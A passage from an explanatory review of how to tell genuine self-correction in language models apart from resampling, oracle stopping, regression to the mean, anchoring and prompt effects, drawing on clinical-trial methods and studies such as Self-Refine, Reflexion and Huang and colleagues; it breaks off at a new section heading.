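# Telling self-correction apart from resampling and prompt effects in language models

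## What self-correction is and what else can make a second answer better

In research on large language models, self-correction means having a model revise its own output without being retrained. Researchers have tried it on arithmetic, program code, translation, question answering and removing toxic language from text. Some studies report sizeable gains, while others find that models do no better, or do worse, after reviewing their own reasoning.

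*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues of work up to 2024, describes self-correction as a loop with three stages. The model writes an initial answer, then feedback on that answer (the critique), then a refined answer with the question, the first answer and the critique all in its prompt. Suppose we ask a model for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 20 km at 10 km/h and returns at 20 km/h, and it answers 15 km/h. In a second prompt, we ask it to look for mistakes, and it writes that 15 is the average of the two speeds, although the ride out took twice as long as the ride back. In a third prompt, we ask for a new answer. The model divides 40 km by 3 hours and correctly answers 13.3 km/h.

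Some experiments leave out the separate critique between the first answer and the revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses this two-step version on SAT questions and word games, and includes the critique only for harder, open-ended problems. Any improvement in the two-step version therefore cannot come from a separate critique.

### Revising alone and revising with help

The cyclist example is a case of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. Much of what is called self-correction does use outside information, such as an error message from running the model's code, a search result that contradicts the first answer, or a hint from a person who has seen the answer key. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models improve their answers when reliable feedback of this kind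 is available. They found no convincing success on general tasks when the model was only prompted to produce its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

*RefineBench* (2025) shows how much more a model can improve with feedback than by refining its answers alone. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, passed 4.7 percent of the benchmark's tasks at the first attempt and 4.6 percent at the fifth when it refined alone. With guided feedback, its pass rate rose from 4.7 to 69.7 percent. In a third condition, the model still refined alone but was given the checklist of what a good answer must contain. That raised its fifth-attempt score by 43.6 points, and the score of Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro by 44.5. With the checklist, both models could evidently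 fix many of the shortcomings in their answers.

Some designs combine self-generated feedback with outside information. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models the correct answer while they wrote hints for themselves, and used a filter to keep that answer out of the hints. The correction is not intrinsic, because the answer key shaped the hints. Even with the answer available during hint writing, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average.

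### Why a rise in accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, revises every answer, and then gets 68 right. Perhaps 12 of the 40 wrong answers became right, a repair rate of 30 percent, and 4 of the 60 right answers became wrong, a damage rate of about 7 percent. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the balance as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

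where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate. Here that is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.067, or 8 points. The formula is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever made the answers change. To credit the critique, one has to know how many of the 12 repairs would have happened without it, and a comparison of first answers with second answers contains no such number.

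There are at least seven other ways to get the 8 points.

- The second answer is another draw. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a fresh attempt at the cyclist problem might give 13.3 with no critique at all.
- Only wrong answers got a second try. When the experimenter uses the answer key to choose which answers to revise or when to stop (oracle stopping), lucky changes raise the score and no right answer is ever at risk.
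- The model wrote more text. Working through a problem at greater length often helps, and a critique adds length whether or not anything in it is true.
- The second prompt was better than the first, or it was leading. Kamoi and colleagues point to studies of harmful replies in which only the revision prompt asked for a harmless one.
- The feedback eliminated an option. A model that has answered "yes" and learns that this was incorrect needs no reasoning to arrive at "no".
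- The grader could not read the first answer. A program that finds no final result in a cut-off reply marks it wrong, so a complete second reply scores as a gain even if the reasoning is the same (format repair).
- The judge was partial. Someone who knows which essay is the revision may expect it to be better and score it accordingly.

The effect of elimination is visible in the results of Igitkhanian and Arakelyan. As a control, they replaced their hints with a bare notice that the previous answer was incorrect. With this notice, one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gained 11 points on yes-or-no questions about sport but only about 1 point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with open numerical answers. The average gain from the notice across models and tasks was 2.45 points, more than half the average gain from the hints, though the two averages do not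 cover exactly the same pairs of model and task.

Several of these explanations can apply to one experiment. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models first gave practical advice and then received the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The experiment measured how carefully the models treated causal claims, so the second prompt named what the first answers lacked. The "recovery rate" also counts only answers that failed the first time. This selection is probably a smaller problem than the leading prompt, because 49 to 56 of each model's 60 answers had failed, and the experimenters also compared scores before and after on all 60.

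The effect of a leading prompt can also depend on the length of the reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied what models do when someone pushes back on an answer, with replies of at most 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The experimenters trained a small classifier on models' internal activations to separate wrong answers that a model kept from wrong answers that it corrected, then tested whether the classifier could also pick out right answers that the model abandoned. With short replies, it did so modestly in all three models, scoring 0.57 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With long replies, the scores for two Qwen3 models lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and the classifier added nothing to what the model's initial confidence already predicted. So in short replies, some of what looks like correction seems to be a general readiness to change answers, which would also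 lead the model to abandon right ones.

### What clinical trials do about this

In medicine, a second measurement can look better than the first because of regression to the mean. Morton and Torgerson (2003), in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*, trace the problem to Francis Galton, who in 1886 compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. Children of unusually tall parents tended to be shorter than their parents, and children of unusually short parents tended to be taller. The same thing happens whenever someone selects a group for extreme values on one measurement and then takes another that correlates with it imperfectly. In Morton and Torgerson's example, more than 80 percent of women who lost bone during their first year on osteoporosis drugs gained bone in the second year on the same treatment. A doctor who had switched their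 drug after the first year would have credited the switch with the improvement.

This is regression to the mean, and retrying only wrong answers makes it more likely. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a standard paper on the subject, the effect is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its baseline value. Here, the baseline value is whether the first answer was wrong.

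Medicine addresses this with a control arm, a group that is selected and measured in the same way but doesn't get the treatment. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, report the advice of a panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened on choosing such groups. They write that an arm with no treatment accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, including spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean.

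In an experiment on self-correction, the untreated arm has to be resampling, which means asking the model the same question again from scratch without showing it its earlier answer. Simply leaving the answer alone wouldn't work, because a text doesn't change by itself the way an untreated patient may recover. The resampling arm must contain the same questions, chosen by the same rule, as the arm with the critique. Experimenters can also put each question through every arm, an advantage over medical trials, where a patient can be in only one.

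A plain control arm can't separate the effect of a treatment's techniques from the effect of the attention that comes with them. Psychotherapy patients, for example, also get hours of a sympathetic person's time, and that may be what helps. Trialists therefore use an attention control, which gives the comparison group a similar amount of contact without the techniques, or a sham treatment, which resembles the real one but lacks its supposed active ingredient. The counterpart for a model is a placebo critique, a text with the look and length of a critique but no information about the answer being revised. In the cyclist example, it might be a paragraph on the importance of careful reading. The gain after a placebo critique is a second-pass effect. Whatever a real critique adds to that gain is the content effect, which depends on the critique's information about the particular answer.

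The distinction also matters for evidence in favour of self-critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what is lost, and finds that an explicit critique stage improves refinement in most settings. The paper interprets this as a sign that the critique provides useful feedback, not just a larger token budget. The result is evidence against the view that critiques have no effect. But removing a critique removes both its content and the extra tokens it adds, and separating their effects would require replacing the critique with filler of equal length.

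Attention controls are hard to build. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy for depression with education about the illness. The education sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and 73 percent of patients completed at least 12 of the 16, compared with 87 percent for the therapy. In practice the control was a different and less engaging treatment. Conversely, *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a review of pain research, warns that a control credible enough to hold patients' interest may contain unintended active ingredients. A placebo critique has the same weakness, since generic advice such as "check each step" might still fix an arithmetic slip. But text is easier to match than therapy, because an experimenter can hold layout, tone and length nearly constant while changing the content.

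Blinding means concealing who received which treatment. It prevents patients and doctors from behaving differently because they know the treatment, and it prevents the hopes of those assessing the outcome from biasing their assessment. A placebo critique keeps a model from responding differently to the treatment, so long as the text does not reveal that the critique is a placebo. Preventing bias in the assessment requires blind scoring, in which the grader does not know which answer is the revision or which arm produced it.

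How much blinding matters depends on what the grader has to judge. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies and concluded that trials with unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits modestly. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found a negligible effect when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. But for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessment made treatments look considerably better, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64, where 1 would mean no difference. Blinding therefore matters more when a person or a model grades an essay, which takes subjective judgment much as deciding whether a patient seems better does, than when a program compares 13.3 with the answer key, since the program has no expectations that could bias it.

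### Worth the cost, or caused by the critique?

Whether to use a critique loop and why it works are separate questions. Someone running a model wants to know whether the loop gives better answers than anything else the same money would buy, while someone studying the model wants to know what causes the improvement, and in particular whether the content of the critique does. For behavioural treatments, Freedland and colleagues separate the questions of whether a treatment works at all, how well it does against a real alternative, and how or why it works. They observe that the best comparator for one question is unlikely to be the best for another.

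The obvious alternative use of the compute spent on self-correction is self-consistency, introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples several independent answers to the same question and returns the most common one. It works because sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5 to 74.4 percent with 40 samples per question and no critique. Voting requires final answers that can be counted, so it suits numbers and multiple choice but does not transfer directly to essays. Where voting does apply, the three model calls used for an answer, a critique and a revision could instead produce three answers to vote on.

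A fair test of self-correction's value therefore gives each method the same amount of a stated resource, such as model calls or generated tokens. Such matching is not always appropriate in behavioural trials. When a six-session therapy is compared with a ten-session one, Freedland and colleagues advise against padding the shorter one, because patients would not get the padded version in practice. Repeated sampling has no standard length to preserve, so an experimenter can draw answers until they have used as much of the resource as the self-correction loop.

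A method's feedback can improve answers even when the method shows no advantage over resampling. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three small code models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models had four new attempts per case in each condition. When the prompt contained the failed program and facts from running it, they solved 26 cases. When generic filler replaced the facts, they solved 15 fewer, so the content of the feedback appears to have mattered, although the contrast changed direction in a small separate sample. Blind resampling, which discarded the failed program and asked again, also solved 26. İşcan stresses that a tie in one sample does not establish that the two methods are equally good, but the result gives no reason to prefer feedback over resampling.

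The reverse can also happen. Chen and colleagues ran two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, through a review loop and saw accuracy rise by up to 27.5 points. Among cases where both answers were readable, the net gain was zero in all five combinations of model and task. A user who needs readable answers still benefits, though a clearer format instruction in the first prompt might achieve the same result with less compute. If a placebo critique did as well as a real one, and both beat voting with the same amount of compute, it would make sense to keep the second pass and drop the critique.

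## What pure chance predicts when a model answers twice

A model that resamples its answers to a set of questions cannot correct its first answers, because they are not in the prompt. Some wrong answers will still become right by chance, so evidence of self-correction has to show more of these changes than resampling alone would produce.

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question correctly on one draw. Each question has its own *p*, and we assume for now that the two draws are independent. The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p) × p. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p × (1 − p), which is the same. So for any mix of questions, the expected share of answers that go from wrong to right equals the expected share that go from right to wrong. Both are the mean of p(1 − p) over the questions, so the expected score does not change.

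Here is what this gives for 100 questions of three kinds.

| Questions | p | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 0.9 | 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 40 medium | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 hard | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All 100 | | 58 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

On the second draw, 15.4 of the 42 wrong answers become right, a repair rate of 37 percent, and 15.4 of the 58 right answers become wrong, a damage rate of 27 percent. The expected score therefore stays at 58. But if the experimenter uses the answer key to retry only the 42 wrong answers, no right answers can be lost, and the expected score rises to 73.4 without any self-correction.

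That rise is regression to the mean. The 42 wrong answers include 4 from easy questions and 20 from medium ones. The model missed these partly by chance, so it may get them right when sampled again.

Repairs and damage balance only on average. With these 100 questions, the net change in a single run has a standard deviation of about 5.5 questions, so a model that merely resamples will gain 8 points or more in roughly one run in eleven. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, accounts for this variation by leaving out the questions whose outcome stayed the same and treating each of the others as a coin toss. For the model that went from 60 right answers to 68 through 12 repairs and 4 damaged answers, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

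Real experiments produce both even and uneven splits. *After the Fix* (2026) compared AI agents that used a record of earlier work with agents that used a corrected version of it. In one setting, ten of every hundred tasks went from failure to success with the correction and ten went from success to failure, so the score stayed at 45 percent. In another, 46 failures became successes and only 2 successes became failures, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. But the agents had succeeded at 22 of those 46 tasks with no record, so in those cases the correction only undid harm from the uncorrected record.

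### The chance rate depends on how much questions differ

Accuracy alone does not determine how many wrong answers a redraw will repair. If every question had p = 0.58, a redraw would repair 58 percent of the wrong answers and damage 42 percent of the right ones. If the model were always right on 58 questions and always wrong on the other 42, nothing would ever change. In general, the repair rate under resampling is

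r = a − V / (1 − a)

where *a* is the initial accuracy and *V* is the variance of *p* across questions (0.0896 in the example). To learn what chance would do, an experimenter therefore has to sample each question several times.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this to compare successive versions of a model question by question. Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 hard multiple-choice questions from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 was wrong all ten times on 906 questions and right all ten times on 524. Redrawing changed whether its answer was right on only the remaining 570. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* ran GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through code-repair loops and found that recovery there also depended overwhelmingly on the task.

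To identify questions on which accuracy had really changed between versions, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. It divides a change in score by the standard error of the difference, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten tries, 163 showed a reliable improvement and none a reliable decline. Of the 187 that it got right at least eight times, 105 showed a reliable decline and none a reliable improvement. Testing Llama 3.1 only on the questions Llama 3 had failed would therefore have shown a large improvement.

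Cacioli describes this as regression toward the middle of the accuracy range. Some of it is unavoidable, since a question with a score near zero has almost no room to fall. But chance does not explain all the changes. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the shuffled data seldom produced as many reliable changes in either direction as the Llama pair showed, though the number of deteriorations between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 was within the range of chance. The losses also fell in different subjects, physics for Llama and law for Qwen, which regression alone would not explain. Two versions are also different models, so *p* itself can change between them, whereas in the null model for self-correction *p* stays the same and only the draw changes.

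The spread of *p* also affects comparisons between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which a weaker model repaired 26.8 percent of its errors and a stronger one 16.7 percent. Resampling can produce the same ordering. Suppose a better model raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 on the easy questions above and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the medium ones, but leaves it unchanged on the hard ones. Accuracy rises from 58 to 78 percent, but the chance repair rate falls from 37 to 26 percent, because most of the better model's remaining errors are on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Li's gap may have another cause, but showing that from repair rates requires a resampling baseline for each model.

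### Breaking even

Revision raises accuracy only if the repairs, (1 − a) × r, outweigh the damage, a × d. In terms of the repair rate *r* and the damage rate *d*, that means

r / d > a / (1 − a)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates how steeply this requirement rises with accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate, and at 95 percent more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about strong models, which have so many right answers that even a small damage rate can turn a lot of them wrong.

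Independent redraws fall exactly on the break-even line. In the worked example, the repair rate is 1.38 times the damage rate, which equals the ratio of right to wrong answers (58 to 42). So whenever accuracy is above one half and some outcomes change, chance alone makes the repair rate higher than the damage rate. A higher repair rate is therefore not a sign of correction, and accuracy can even fall sharply despite it. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40 percent) and damaged 114 of its 419 right ones (27 percent). Its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent.

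Models revising alone can lose accuracy in the same way. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on a second pass. On the arithmetic set GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong answers and made only 3.2 percent of its right ones wrong, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent. Llama3-8B corrected 44.9 percent of its wrong answers and made 8.3 percent of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent.

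Many papers publish only the two accuracies, which don't determine how often the model repaired a wrong answer. Reitich shows this with figures from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. The model might have repaired none of its 9 wrong answers and damaged 8 right ones, or repaired all 9 and damaged 17, so its repair rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

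### Retrying until the answer is right

With oracle stopping, a model can have many draws, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one of *k* retries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model will usually miss a question with p = 0.1 on one draw, but ten retries will produce at least one correct answer 65 percent of the time. In the worked example, the score climbs from 58 to 73.4 after one round of retries, to 80.4 after two and to 84.4 after three. The repair rate drops from 37 to 26 to 20 percent because each round takes the easier questions out of the pool, even though the model's chance of answering any given question correctly stays the same.

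*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows such a curve for small code models. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The first two retries produced 46 to 53 percent of the gain. Blind resampling alone raised the smallest Qwen model from 56.6 to 74.9 percent of tasks solved in eight retries.

The formula applies only if something can recognise the right answer when it appears. *The Self-Verification Cliff* found that, on competition mathematics, at least one of eight samples from GPT-5.4-mini was correct for 54.7 percent of problems. When the model had to choose among its own samples, it picked a correct one for only 41.9 percent of problems.

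In multiple choice, a retry also lets the model rule out its first choice if the experimenter retries only wrong answers and tells the model so. A random guesser with four options scores 25 percent at first. On the remaining 75 percent, it picks among the other three options and gets a third right, which raises its score to 50 percent. If it ignored the hint and drew again from all four options, it would reach only 43.75 percent. With two options, a guesser that uses the hint reaches 100 percent.

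Elimination can help even more when a model prefers some options to others. If a model picks the right option with probability *p* and a certain wrong one with probability *q*, ruling out that wrong one raises the chance of a right answer to *p* / (1 − *q*), provided the model's relative preferences among the remaining options stay the same. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, the chance rises from 30 to 60 percent. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan told models only that an answer was incorrect, and they attribute part of the resulting gains to this narrowing of the options.

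### Models of repeated revision

Yang and colleagues measure a second pass with two rates. The "confidence level" is the share of right answers the model keeps (1 − d), and the "critique score" is the repair rate. Together they distinguish models that rarely change an answer from models that often do. DeepSeek-7B, for instance, kept 95.9 percent of its right GSM8K answers but repaired only 5.6 percent of the wrong ones, so its accuracy barely changed.

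The experiment measured less than these names suggest, because the second prompt only repeated the question and the model wrote no separate critique. The paper also assumes that the critique score is never above the initial accuracy and that the confidence level is never below it. When the question was simply repeated, this held in 65 of the 66 pairings of eleven models with six test sets. Pure resampling has the same property, because *r* in the formula above can never exceed *a*, and the share of right answers that survive a redraw, a + V/a, can never be below *a*. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that keeps a wrong answer it could correct from one for which the question is too hard. Fresh draws can help, because if they are often correct, the model could have given the right answer but kept the wrong one.

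A later paper by the same group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extends the decomposition to many rounds. It treats every answer as being in one of two states, right or wrong, with the same repair and damage rates in each round. This is a two-state Markov model, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Accuracy after each round is

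new a = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r

and it approaches r / (r + d), with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of 1 − r − d each time. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the single-round rates predict 78.1 percent after one round, 81.5 after two and 84.4 in the end. The group found that such predictions closely matched real curves over five rounds. When an oracle protected right answers, accuracy converged to 100 percent, but blind retries would do the same on any set where every *p* is above zero.

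Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two states to decide when to stop revising. They recommend another round only while r / d exceeds a / (1 − a). In their tests on mathematics and common-sense questions, models with a damage rate below about 0.5 percent held or gained accuracy, such as o3-mini (up 3.4 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6), while models with higher rates, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify first cut its damage rate from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. With no damage, a net gain of 0.2 points means the model repaired almost no answers, so the prompt seems mainly to have stopped it from changing them.

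These models describe how accuracy changes, and a user can apply them without knowing why answers change. They can't be used to work out how much of a repair rate another draw would have produced. The two states also leave out how hard each question is. In the worked example, a question answered correctly at first is answered correctly again 73 percent of the time, no matter how many fresh draws come between. Chaining the one-step rates over two rounds predicts only 64 percent, because the chain treats every wrong intermediate answer as equally hard to repair. Reitich tested chaining on a sequence of three real model calls. Within each sample of problems, the average error was 2 to 6 percentage points, but the largest error for a single type of problem reached 13.

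### When the first answer stays in view

In self-correction, the second draw is not independent of the first, because the model sees its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of seeing that answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for a final choice, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most conditions, the second prompt also contained advice supposedly from another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 32.5 percent of its answers when the first was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first was visible and the prompt contained no advice.

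This pull towards the first answer is called anchoring, and it affects longer outputs too. In Verma's experiment, models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started from scratch.

Anchoring alone lowers both flip rates but keeps the number of repaired answers equal to the number damaged. Suppose the model in the worked example keeps its first answer half the time, regardless of what it is, and otherwise samples a new one. On average, it then repairs 7.7 answers and damages 7.7, so its repair rate is 18 percent and its damage rate is 13 percent. The low damage rate could be mistaken for good judgement, even though the model never assessed its answers.

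The prompt can affect how often a model changes its answer. In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues compared the plain repeat of the question with a prompt that told Llama3-8B its answer was probably correct and another that asked "Are you sure?" Across three test sets, the average repair rate was 29 percent with the plain repeat, 15 percent with the reassuring prompt and 49 percent with the doubting one. The damage rates were 9, 4 and 32 percent, in the same order. The doubting prompt led to many more repairs, but by the net-change formula it lowered accuracy on all three sets.

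Some errors also survive because the model makes the same mistake when it checks. In *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, Brilliant (2026) proves that further rounds of self-critique add no independent evidence if a shared blind spot governs both the answer and the check, so that the check has no separate access to the truth. Whether a real model meets that condition has to be tested. As a sign that errors do overlap, Brilliant cites a study of over 350 models. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

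A model may persist in an error even when it has the knowledge to fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied errors that models can correct in outside text but not in their own, and measured an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training. Appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), presenting a model's claim as somebody else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself. That experiment used only tasks on which a plain check had already failed, so a second plain check is needed to show how many would have succeeded without either change.

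### What would count as detecting an error

Resampling and uniform anchoring both predict equal numbers of repaired and damaged answers. If every answer goes through the second pass and repairs clearly outnumber damage, neither can fully explain the result. On GSM8K, for example, Llama3-8B repaired about 13 answers and damaged about 6 per 100 questions. The surplus could still come from longer reasoning or a better prompt. Chen and colleagues also add terms to the formula to account for answers that the grader could not read.

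Even random changes can produce a surplus if they mostly go in a helpful direction. In *LUCID* (2026), a language model judged whether individual reasoning steps were sound, then judged them again after feedback on its biases. Its accuracy rose from 79.0 to 85.3 percent. As a control, the experimenters randomly flipped some of the first ratings within each type of step, shifting the rates by the amounts indicated in the diagnosis of the model's biases. These flips closed the accuracy gap without any step being rechecked. However, they scored only half as well on F1 for the wrong steps, so the evidence of detection came from which ratings changed. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that are flagged.

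A model can also gain accuracy by returning to its most common answer. Suppose the model in the worked example redraws only when its first answer differs from the one it gives most often. Suppose too that each hard question has one wrong answer that the model gives most often, and that no answer is most common on the medium questions. The model then repairs 3.6 answers on the easy questions and damages 1.8 on the hard ones, for an overall gain of 1.8 points. This method does use real information about which answers are unusual for the model, but a vote over several samples would identify them too.

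Comparing right and wrong first answers to the same question gives stronger evidence. An experimenter can draw many first answers, have the model review each one, and check whether it changes the wrong ones more often than the right ones. Because the question is the same, its difficulty cannot explain a difference. The test is most informative on questions the model usually gets wrong, since a fresh draw seldom corrects the answer and a vote tends to confirm the mistake. If review corrects these answers much more often than fresh draws do, and leaves the occasional right answer unchanged, the model has probably found the error.

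## Before-and-after studies and retries of known wrong answers

The simplest way to test self-correction is to score a model's first answers, have the model revise them, and score the revisions. In some experiments the model revises every answer, while in others it revises only those the experimenter knows are wrong. The two most prominent methods of 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, show why that choice matters.

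### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and mainly compared the results with the same model's first output. Scores improved by about 20 points on average. GPT-4, for example, sped up 36.0 percent of programs, up from 27.3 percent. When it had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, its coverage score rose from 15 to 45 percent.

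Scores on mathematics barely changed. GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 percent. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. The gain grew to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. This fits a model that can fix some errors but rarely notices them, although retrying the same wrong answers without feedback could produce a similar gain.

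The largest gain came in dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. The two dialogue scores add up to 100 for all three models, so they appear to be shares of a vote between the first reply and the refined one. Judges with no preference would split 50 to 50, so the refined replies clearly won, but the 49-point gap is a winning margin and doesn't measure how much the quality improved.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop for agents. The agent attempts a task and gets a signal of success or failure. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then tries again with that reflection in its prompt. The paper reports gains of 22 points on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 20 on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and 11 on HumanEval (short Python programs).

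Unlike many later experiments, Reflexion included a plain retry baseline on two of these three. In ALFWorld, the baseline agent started over whenever the Reflexion agent would have stopped to reflect. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials. This baseline controls for the number of attempts, but not for the extra text in the prompt.

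The HotpotQA baseline is harder to interpret. The baseline agents retried their failed questions with some randomness in their word choice (a temperature of 0.7) and solved none of them. One agent had failed 39 of the 100 questions. If it had a 5 percent chance of solving each one on a retry, a single retry of all 39 would have produced at least one success about 86 percent of the time. One possible reason it didn't is that the grading accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. A model that keeps phrasing a correct answer differently from the reference will keep failing, and a reflection might help by changing the phrasing.

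A further control on HotpotQA put the latest failed attempt in the prompt without a reflection. The agent solved about eight more questions in a hundred when the reflection was added, which is some evidence that the reflection itself helped. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving.

### The same loop with and without the answer key

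Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, took their prompts from Reflexion and from a similar method by Kim and colleagues. They first ran the loop with oracle stopping, as the earlier experiments did, then removed the answer key and let the model revise every answer. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and GPT-4 answered samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA). CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The scores are percentages.

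| Model and test set | First answer | With the key, up to two rounds | Without the key, one round | Without the key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
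| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the answer key limited retries to wrong answers, and none rose without it. The key turned losses into gains by preventing the model from changing right answers. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer on GSM8K about three quarters of the time over two rounds. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

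On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent in one round, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a request for review may lead the model to switch to one of them. The prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which is hard to follow without changing the answer. The result also depended on the model version. Huang and colleagues chose this version of GPT-3.5 because another one almost always judged its first answer correct. The size of the fall is therefore specific to one model and one prompt, but on GSM8K they tried several feedback prompts and none improved the score.

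They also calculated how well random guessing would do with the answer key. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so when the model's first answer is wrong, the guesser picks from the other four and rules out each wrong option as it goes. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8 percent, the guesser reaches 87.9 percent after two rounds, only 1.8 points below GPT-3.5's own retries. Starting from GPT-4's 82.0 percent, it reaches 91.0 percent, 5.5 points above GPT-4's own retries. After four rounds it scores 100 percent, because only the right option is left.

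GSM8K questions have no answer options to eliminate, and Huang and colleagues give no equivalent baseline for them. When the answer key was used to identify wrong answers, GPT-3.5 corrected 35 percent of its GSM8K errors in two rounds. Without a resampling arm, we can't tell how many of those errors it would have corrected by answering again from scratch.

Huang and colleagues attribute Reflexion's gains to its use of oracle labels. Reflexion did use the correct answers to decide which HotpotQA questions to retry. But its baseline agents retried with the same signal and gained nothing, so the signal alone doesn't explain why the reflecting agents did better. In ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action more than three times with the same response or had taken more than 30 actions. The criticism therefore applies more to the before-and-after gain on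 HotpotQA than to Reflexion as a whole.

### Scores that cannot fall

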